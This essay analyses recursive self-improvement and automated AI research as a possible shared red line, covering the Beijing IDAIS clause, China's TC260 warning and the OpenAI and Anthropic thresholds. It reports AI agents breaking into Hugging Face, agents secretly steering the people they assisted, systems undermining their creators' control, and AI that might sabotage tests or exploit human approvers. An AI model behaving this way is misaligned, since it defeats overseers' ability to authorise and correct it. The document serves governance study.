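# Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research as a Shared Red Line Between China and the West

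## What do self-improvement, automated AI research and red line mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build the next, so each round can speed up the one after. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and it remained theoretical for decades. AI companies now use their systems to write code and run experiments for later ones, and OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build "an automated AI researcher".

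People in China and the West have said that this prospect worries them. In March 2024, scientists from both sides met in Beijing and drew a red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval. Western developers have written policies that call for extra precautions when an AI system can speed up AI research. In September 2026, TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity, described recursive self-improvement as a trend already under way and said it might escape human control. The wording of these statements overlaps a good deal. It is much less clear whether the scientists, the companies and the committee mean the same thing and would stop the same behaviour, partly because of the vocabulary they use.

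### A worked example

Suppose a company needs ten months of work to build an AI model. People then take two months to examine it and decide whether to build a successor, meaning a new AI system that an existing one helps to design or train. Suppose also that each model is so much better at AI research than its predecessor that it halves the work on the next one, while the two months for people to decide stay the same. Each generation would then take this long:

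| Generation | Work alone (months) | Work plus human decision (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

With people deciding at every step, five generations take a little over 29 months. The interval between models keeps shrinking but never drops below two months, so the company cannot build more than six models a year. If the company drops the human decision, the fifth model takes under three weeks, and by the same arithmetic every later generation, however many there are, arrives before month twenty.

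No real laboratory could do that, and the result depends entirely on the assumption of halving. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, discuss the same issue using a quantity they call *r*, the returns to research effort. It applies when AI does all the research, and it compares the growth of that AI workforce with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, as in the table, continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress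 would take about five weeks.

That condition is far from certain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates rest on little data and a stylised model. They add that too few chips for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more could also slow the loop. A three-month training run would make the table's pace impossible from the third row on. The researchers judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though they expect newer systems to come close.

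### Four activities under one phrase

An AI system can change itself while people are using it. It may rewrite its memory, its tools or the code around it, or adjust its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and orders such changes by how long they last. A revised answer lasts for one task, a weight update made during use lasts for a session, and changes to tools and memory can accumulate indefinitely. Not every such change is an improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classification by Yampolskiy whose lowest level is plain self-modification, since a computer virus can rewrite its own code without getting better at anything. The next level is weak recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns.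 In the strong form, the system gets better at improving itself, and no deployed system has convincingly reached this level.

A system can also train a successor by writing training data for a different model or grading that model's answers, and may itself stay unchanged. Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether the system must modify itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as a system taking part in modifying itself, keeping the change and continuing to work in its revised form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasizes that self-modification isn't necessary, since the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

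The choice of definition affects which systems a rule would cover. At a closed meeting in London in December 2025, participants discussed an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. Such a ban would cover a model that learns while in use, but not a model with fixed weights that a company uses to train its next one.

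Automated AI research is a broader term than recursive self-improvement. It covers AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, from writing code to choosing and running experiments, with more or less human direction. It need not produce a loop of self-improvement, since an AI system might make a training program run faster without making the research process behind the speed-up more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement only once the research process works on itself. A rising share of AI labour in a laboratory is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that each round of research is speeding up the next.

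People can have a large or very small role in automated research. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In a fully automated cycle, people would not do either of those things or decide whether to use the results. AI systems would build their successors with nobody directing, checking or permitting the work.

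Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for something close to this: an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". OpenAI uses the phrase more loosely, for AI that helps develop more capable AI which can contribute to further advances, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, uses it for any process in which AI assists its own research and development and the resulting systems assist it further. Both columns of the table show recursive self-improvement under the looser definitions, but only the column without people could meet Anthropic's.

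"Without people" can mean several things. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates three functions that a company can pass to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. Decisions include setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release. Human approval, a person's explicit permission for a step in building or changing an AI system, is only a form of authorisation. A company could let AI agents do all the work, review it and propose what to do next, and still have a person approve each costly or hard-to-reverse step.

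The value of the signature is open to question. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people it assisted chose that option 86% of the time.

### Speed and authorisation

Two fears stand behind the worry about self-improvement, and people often voice them in one breath.

One concern is that progress will become too fast to oversee. Chan and colleagues use the term intelligence explosion for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Safety research could fall behind in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that many specialists doubt that work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems follow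 human intentions, would keep up with other capabilities. This could happen without an AI system disobeying anyone, in a company where a responsible person had approved each step.

The other fear is that AI systems will make changes nobody authorised. A system with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on, or sabotage the tests that would reveal them. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin to arise with today's systems, because companies already give AI agents access to the research that shapes later models.

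Both feared developments can end in loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese), where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. One rule would not necessarily deal with both, even though they can end the same way.

As the worked example shows, a rule can address either speed or unauthorised change without addressing the other. If a rule requires a person to approve every new generation, the company can comply while the interval between models still falls from twelve months to less than three. If a different rule allows only one generation a year, an AI system that secretly trains a successor once every twelve months stays within the limit. The second rule might satisfy a government worried about speed, but it would not help one worried about unauthorised change.

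Slowing the loop is also different from weakening it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a loop as self-amplifying when an improvement in AI research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. It separates measures that mainly change the pace of development from measures that change this balance. The two months of human decision-making in the example change the pace, because they delay every generation but each model still halves the work on the next.

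In practice the fears reinforce each other. In the example, human decisions take up a sixth of the cycle in the first generation and about three quarters in the fifth, so the temptation to shorten them grows with each generation. Something like this has begun on a small scale. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once its AI systems were producing much more code. Reviewers with more output than they can read may approve it without checking or pass the checking to other AI agents. A rule on approval could then stay in force while the speed of the work made the approval meaningless. This gives regulators good reason to care about both, though a rule about one does not cover the other.

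### Red lines, capability thresholds and warnings

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross under any circumstances. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives as examples AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation, break into computer systems or enable the development of weapons of mass destruction. It applies the idea both to harmful uses by people and to harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Self-improvement can be a use, if a company orders its model to train a successor, or autonomous behaviour, if the model does so unasked. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, at research institutes in Beijing, likewise want red lines to constrain both advanced AI and the people and organisations involved with it.

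The most relevant red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, sets the red line at self-improvement without human approval. The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who received it enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The scientists cannot enforce the proposal themselves and asked governments to do so.

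A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers define these thresholds in advance in safety frameworks, which are company policies for handling severe risks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A developer may expect to reach a threshold and continue under tighter precautions, whereas a red line rules out continuing. The same ability could be a red line for one body and a threshold for another.

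One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from AI systems doing research, rather than from more money, chips or staff. A company that doubled its pace after doubling its chips and staff might be no closer to such a threshold. Because the measure tracks speed, it would not capture a single unauthorised act by an AI system.

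Setting a threshold on self-improvement is harder than it seems from the definition. According to The Future Society's record of the London meeting, participants pointed out that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and that the process is continuous, so any chosen limit will look arbitrary. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* places the turning point where research gains balance research difficulty, not at a particular level of intelligence. A test of what one model can do might therefore miss it, because the developer would also need to know how hard the next advance is.

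A warning in a policy document identifies a danger and calls for attention to it, without setting a limit or a consequence. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) contains one. After describing the trend towards recursive self-improvement, the committee asked whether the technology might come to move at a speed, or in a direction, that people can neither foresee nor control. The question "demands attention and vigilance", in the English wording given in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A company could not breach this warning. To turn it into a threshold, TC260 would have to name a measurable level and a duty that begins there, and to turn it into a red line, it would have to forbid an act.

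## What does the scientists' rule from Beijing forbid?

In October 2023, four computer scientists started the dialogues that led to the rule. They were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award. The four invited colleagues from China, North America and Europe to Ditchley Park, near Oxford, where the group signed a first statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre, reproduces it in English and Chinese. The signatories recommended "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. The statement didn't specify any red lines or mention self-improvement.

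The list of red lines dates from the second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI, a Chinese research institute. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the participants spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and produced the statement from those discussions. The next day they took it to Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.ai.

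The Western signatories included Bengio, Russell, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Yao and Zhang signed on the Chinese side, as did Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI also signed, as did ByteDance's head of research. The organisers' list has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

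The statement doesn't bind any of these people, or any company or government. In a news report carried by Today in the Markets, Bengio described the lines as ones that "governments around the world should impose". The clause on self-improvement is therefore best read as a draft that scientists handed to lawmakers, and like a draft, it has gaps.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

IDAIS proposed that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval ...". The clause, headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", extends this to exact copies and to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Copying, or self-replication, is a separate subject with its own literature, but it matters here because the clause sets the same conditions for copying and improvement. The clause is the first of five, and the others concern power seeking, help with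 weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

Read strictly, "improve itself" covers any gain at all. An AI agent that saves a note about a mistake and avoids the mistake next time has improved itself, so a person would have to approve the note. Many ordinary products would break the rule. On a looser reading, only a substantial gain in general ability counts. This is surely closer to what the scientists were worried about, but the clause doesn't specify how large the gain must be or which abilities matter.

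**"Be able to"** is the hardest phrase to interpret. It could refer to what a system has access to, in which case a company could comply by keeping even a highly skilled model away from its own weights, training code and spare chips. A stolen copy or a security hole could then put a compliant model in violation. On the stricter reading, the system must lack the skill itself. A developer whose model could train a better one unaided would have to remove that ability or stop building such models, however well it restricted the model's access.

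The text has evidence that the self-improvement line forbids the ability itself, and evidence that it forbids only the act. The line on power seeking forbids systems to "take actions" of a certain kind. The drafters could have worded the self-improvement line the same way, but they chose "able to" instead, which suggests that they wanted to forbid more than the act. The line on deception, however, covers systems that mislead people about their "likelihood or capability to cross" the earlier lines. If a system can be capable of crossing a line without having crossed it, then capability alone isn't a breach.

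The rule's condition about human approval and assistance doesn't settle which reading is right, because its two parts fit different readings. A system's ability to improve itself without *approval* depends mostly on whether access controls can stop it, while its ability to do so without *assistance* depends mostly on its skill. The strict reading also has the odd consequence that approval could never bring a model that can improve itself unaided back within the rule, because the model would still have that ability.

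**"Approval and assistance."** A sign that reads "no entry without a ticket and a passport" tells visitors to bring both. Read that way, the clause forbids any self-improvement that lacks either condition. A company's lawyer might prefer to read it as forbidding only self-improvement that lacks both. The two readings part ways in the middle rows:

| What people did | If the clause requires both | If one is enough |
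|---|---|---|
| Approved the improvement and helped to make it | Complies | Complies |
| Approved it but did none of the work | Breach | Complies |
| Helped to make it, though nobody approved | Breach | Complies |
| Neither | Breach | Breach |

The second row describes a fully automated laboratory where people only give approval at the end. In the worked example of the ten-month model, suppose AI systems do all ten months of the work and people spend two months deciding whether to go on. The company then breaks the rule every time on the stricter reading, unless deciding counts as assisting, and never on the looser one. Approval only covers authorisation, so "assistance" is the part of the clause that could slow an AI-driven speed-up, because it requires people to do some of the work and people are slow.

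The case in the third row is more ordinary than it looks. If an AI agent proposes a training run and an engineer starts it without asking anyone, the engineer has assisted. Whether the engineer has also approved the run depends on who has the authority to approve it.

The rule also leaves open how much human help is enough. If buying the chips or keeping the power on counts as assistance, every laboratory meets the assistance requirement and it excludes no one. If assistance means a substantial share of the research, someone has to specify that share, and it would need revising as AI systems take over more of the work.

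The rule could require fresh approval for each improvement or a single approval for a whole programme. Its link between copying and improvement supports the looser reading. Companies start new copies of their models all day to serve customers, and nobody approves each one, so the rule is workable for copies only if a general permission is enough. The same words govern improvement. On that reading, a company could give approval once, in the first month, and run every later generation on it. The approval requirement would then permit the column of the worked example in which people decide nothing between models.

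The word "explicit" narrows this a little. It seems to exclude permission that a system infers from silence or from a broad instruction to do whatever it takes. It doesn't require the person to understand what they are approving, so a manager who signs after reading an AI's slanted summary has still given explicit approval. The red line on deception covers only part of this problem, since it concerns misleading a system's designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

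Read loosely, **"human"** means any person, including a hobbyist who approves the self-improvement of a model whose weights are free to download, or a thief who has stolen the weights. A strict reader would want approval from someone responsible for the system or from a public authority, but the English clause mentions neither. On the loose reading, the rule restrains AI systems that act alone, but people who want a runaway process can authorise it.

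The dialogues publish their statements in both English and Chinese, and the versions don't always match. In the English text from Ditchley Park, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. The Chinese text in CHAI's announcement uses *bixu* ("must") instead of "should", and adds that developers must prove this in order to obtain the regulators' approval (*pizhun*). A Chinese reader would therefore understand the sentence as requiring an official permit, which is stricter than what the English conveys.

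The English and Chinese versions of the Beijing statement also differ in a passage on the Cold War. The English appeal to "coordinate" is an appeal to cooperate (*hezuo*) in the Chinese, though the Chinese text from Ditchley Park had used the usual word for coordination. The difference may be only stylistic, but a shared red line needs common rules, and governments can cooperate without adopting them.

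The Beijing rule also covers "creating new AI systems," so it applies to a model that builds a stronger one without changing itself, even if the new system shares none of its weights.

It remains unclear how much the older system must contribute to a new one for the rule to apply. On a loose reading, the rule covers only a system that creates the new one itself, so a model that writes training data for a human team is a tool. On a strict reading, any substantial contribution counts. Both readings allow a project if people approve it and do much of the work, so the difference begins to matter only as the human contribution shrinks towards nothing.

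The phrase "similar or greater abilities" also leaves a gap. A system could build a set of small specialised models, each weaker than itself overall but better at one research task. The clause covers these models if abilities are compared one by one, but not if whole systems are compared, even though together the models might speed up the next round of research more than a single general successor would.

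### How the scientists wanted governments to keep the lines

The statement also contains what its signatories called a roadmap to enforcement. They asked governments to immediately require registration of AI models and training runs above certain computing power or capability thresholds. Registration would show governments which advanced systems existed on their territory and give them ways to stop dangerous ones from being distributed and operated. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. Later, multilateral institutions would take over part of the work.

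These tools suit some forms of self-improvement better than others. A register of training runs would probably include a large run for a successor, which uses a great deal of computing power, but it would not reveal an agent that rewrites its own tools or memory, which uses very little.

IDAIS wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories did not say whom developers must convince. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, repeating a figure from the first dialogue.

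The demand for proof makes the meaning of "able to" matter in practice. A developer can test whether a model is able to train a better one when evaluators give it the means, though a model might fail only because the evaluators prompted it badly. The developer needs a security audit to show that a deployed model has no access to those means. The test and the audit need different specialists, and a regulator would have to know which one the rule requires.

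The Beijing statement also includes no consequence for crossing its red lines. The signatories at Ditchley Park called for immediate shutdown after a breach but did not specify the red lines. Because many of the same people signed both statements, a government could combine them into something close to a complete rule, but the scientists have not published a combined version.

### What later statements kept

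In Beijing the signatories promised to build on their list at future dialogues. There have been three since.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice dialogue of September 2024, keeps the clause by reference. It asks developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing. The Beijing roadmap did not specify who should receive such demonstrations. The statement does not add to the clause's definition, and "such as" leaves each authority free to choose other lines.

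Readers of the Venice statement could also think the scientists had agreed to a stricter rule than they had. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed the statement with a bracketed summary of the Beijing lines, describing them as a ban on developing systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". FAR.AI had used almost the same words in its March announcement. The summary omits the exception for approved and assisted improvement, and only "autonomously" hints at it. The word "can" also makes the rule sound more like a ban on the skill itself.

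The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was mainly about deception. The scientists pointed to evidence that some current systems already undermine their creators' control, and called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. The organisers' summary does not mention self-improvement. Nor does Huanqiu's *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025), a Chinese news report that compares the two meetings. It describes the Beijing consensus as a call for industry to restrain AI research and use so that people would not abuse the technology, and presents control over general-purpose AI as the theme of Shanghai. That account makes the Beijing text mainly about misuse, but its first line hardly reads that way.

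The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, did not address self-improvement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The text is about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control only in one closing sentence, among the broader risks ahead. The scientists focused on misuse because they expected groups with very few resources to acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year.

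Two years after Beijing, however, the scientists proposed far more concrete safeguards against cyberattacks than the self-improvement line has. They wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds together, attach testing and delayed release to them, and write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises alone. This does not show that the scientists changed their minds about self-improvement, since each dialogue has had its own theme.

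### Two attempts to reword it

Yi Zeng signed the first two statements and then criticised the second. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues called its five red lines "somewhat ad hoc" and complained that no theory supported them. In their theory, a catastrophe has three phases. Something triggers a failure, the AI system departs from its purpose and starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. They argue that red lines should remove triggers, speed up the reaction to failures, or put obstacles between the failure and the mass harm.

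None of the four lines they derived from this mentions self-improvement. They place it under the fourth, alongside weapons of mass destruction. That line bars AI from independent research and development on technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or do not clearly benefit it. They concede that this line only partly addresses unregulated self-enhancement, by limiting research that benefits AI alone.

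Zeng and colleagues test the purpose of the research rather than whether people have permitted it. This seems to me a weaker test, since any company will claim that its next model benefits people. They would even allow research without such a benefit if it is "crucial for further AI development", an exception that a laboratory building a successor could nearly always invoke. But they are stricter than the Beijing clause in wanting "stringent oversight by human authorities" at each stage of such research, which settles how often people must be involved and partly settles who they must be. Their first line also helps, because it forbids AI to have even the capability to bypass or mislead human oversight, and they count research among the critical decisions that people must keep.

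The harder question is whether people can do the approving well. Zeng's slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, list among the long-term risks that self-evolving AI might use human limitations to reach its goals. One such limitation is that an overworked person may approve things without reading them, and an approval rule can't prevent that, however it is worded.

The other rewording, in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has had a much larger audience. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the call in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng. Unlike the Beijing list, it was also signed by people at leading Western developers, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security,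 Jason Clinton. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation. The signatories ask governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026.

The call itself contains no line on self-improvement, but the organisers' questions and answers, published on the same page as the French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, include one as an example. It would ban developing or deploying systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit it to a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, so it looks like a quotation of the Beijing clause, but it differs in three places. It adds "significantly", which excludes trivial cases, although nobody has defined the word. It applies "capable of" to a ban on development, which strengthens the reading that the rule forbids the skill itself.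 It also omits "assistance".

That last change matters most because, without the word, a company may hand all the work to AI systems as long as a person authorises the result. The rule then allows the case in the second row of the table, and the clause loses the part that could have limited speed. Further down the same page, the organisers summarise the Beijing statement again as "restricting" systems that can replicate or evolve "without human oversight", which could mean less than authorisation.

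Pachocki, Clinton and Z.ai have not endorsed any of these versions. The organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They have since held six workshops in five countries and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty. Loss of control was one of six shared concerns and came up at every workshop. The Future Society lists it among seven concerns from the London meeting of December 2025, but cautions that participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines raised. The campaign's account of its progress includes no red line that governments have adopted.

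### Objections to the wording, and the replies

The obvious and persistent complaint about the series is that it is vague. Futurism found the Venice statement strong on what governments should do but "relatively vague" about the risks. If people can read a red line in opposite ways, each side can sign it and later deny having crossed it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025) is an essay in favour of such lines, and its argument depends on their being clear and enforceable.

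Defenders reply that the Beijing list was a first step, and Zeng and colleagues accept this. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and asked for methods to put the lines into practice before there was a "meaningful risk" of a system crossing them. The organisers of the Global Call point out that companies have begun to define dangerous capabilities in their own safety policies, and want governments to harmonise and strengthen those definitions.

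I think this is a good defence of the 2024 text but a weaker one now. The signatories set themselves a deadline when they asked for working definitions before the risk became real. Since then, rewordings have made the clause easier to accept but no easier to check. It still has no agreed test, although TC260 now treats self-improvement as already under way.

Other critics think the scientists chose the wrong target. They argue that a list of forbidden acts would not hold back a system that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals, so the rule should forbid building such a system at all. Supporters of the narrower rule answer that self-improvement is a likely route to such a system, and that a ban on it would take effect earlier. This answer depends on how one reads "able to". If a system breaches the rule only when it actually improves itself without permission, the ban may take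 effect too late to be useful. The supporters' argument therefore needs the strict reading, under which having the ability is already a violation, and developers would find that reading the hardest to accept.

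## What happens when a Western developer's threshold on automated AI research is reached?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already set their own capability thresholds on automated AI research in their published safety frameworks. These thresholds depend only on a model's ability, so a model can reach one without having misbehaved. The consequences for the company range from tighter security to a halt in development.

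Some thresholds measure the work a model can replace, such as the job of one engineer or of a whole research staff, which a company can estimate by testing the model. Others measure how much AI systems speed up the development of better models. No test of a single model can establish this, so the company has to examine its record over many months and separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips and staff.

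### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company began rewriting it, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after its next model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement yet, and in September it was still applying the 2025 levels to Astra.

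AI self-improvement is one of three kinds of dangerous ability that OpenAI's framework covers. OpenAI defines it as an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the system itself, so a model that only helps people do this research faster counts. The framework's first version grouped self-improvement with self-replication and long stretches of independent action. OpenAI later made it a separate category because it saw a distinct danger in an acceleration that would be hard to track and whose harms would be hard to predict.

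A model reaches the High level if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what the same researchers could do in 2024. For a company with a thousand researchers, that is like hiring a thousand good engineers. The threshold measures how much work the model adds, and the model doesn't have to replace any particular person.

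When a model reaches OpenAI's High level in self-improvement, the only specific requirement is stricter security. High in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. It is odd that OpenAI doesn't list the last of these for self-improvement, since the danger from self-improvement begins inside the company. A separate provision partly fills the gap by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model can also carry out long harmful plans without direction. OpenAI says the requirements are light because High is an early milestone. The next level will need large investments in safety research and security, and the company wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High.

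The next level, Critical, is "fully automated AI R&D", and a model can reach it in two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it comes early, is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is a lagging indicator, which confirms the change after it has begun. The model must cause a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

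At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt lasts until OpenAI has done this and, under the framework's general rule, put sufficient safeguards in place. If it had done both in advance, it might not have to stop at all, so even Critical is a threshold rather than a red line.

OpenAI makes the judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

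In practice the group works from test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes five tests of self-improvement. In one, the model had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI placed below its indicative threshold for High. Other tests covered writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's chips and speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI cautioned that success at the small training task doesn't show that a model can design and run training at the largest scale. None of the tests could detect the lagging indicator for Critical, because it depends on how quickly the whole company produces new models.

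### A precedent from cybersecurity

No OpenAI model has officially reached Critical in self-improvement, but one has in cybersecurity, where the framework contains the same instruction to halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the cybersecurity threshold. The company encrypted the model's weights, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and added alignment tests that a model had to pass before internal use. It paused noncompliant work until that work complied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the test for Critical in cybersecurity, and the company judged that Astra met it. It released the model on 3 September.

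The first Critical determination led to a partial pause and much heavier controls, and sixteen days after the August post the model was on its way to customers. If OpenAI treated self-improvement the same way, reaching Critical would interrupt the work for weeks. The safeguards might not carry over as well, because many of Astra's protections limit what outside users can do with the model, for instance by making it refuse dangerous requests. A model that speeds up OpenAI's own research is dangerous when it does exactly what its authorised users want.

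OpenAI has since tightened its general procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These measures apply whatever a model's self-improvement level, so OpenAI's everyday practice is already stricter in some respects than what the High level would require.

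OpenAI has also made a promise that goes further than its framework. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that "we should not pursue it" until it can be done safely. The post says the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choice, but it has no procedure for making such a choice. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership could end a halt without consulting any public. The post also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, together with finding ways to keep people in the loop.

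### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to require a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), at each successive capability threshold. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold on AI research into two, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). A model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Reaching it required stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. The upper threshold applied if AI accelerated effective scaling, a measure that combines growth in computing power with better training methods, enough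 to fit two years of progress at the average 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. Reaching it required even stronger security.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy tied each capability level, including both of these thresholds, to measures for keeping risk acceptable, with a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't meet them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which Williams and Freund call the most significant update so far. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

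Critics saw this as a broken promise. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists, among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone would not make the world safer if its competitors carried on. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that it no longer has any unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

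The defence came partly from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy. Another essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author writes in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of deception, but it implies that the company could remove the pause before reaching the threshold, so the pause was never a firm limit and anyone who relied on it had misread the policy.

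### The twofold threshold

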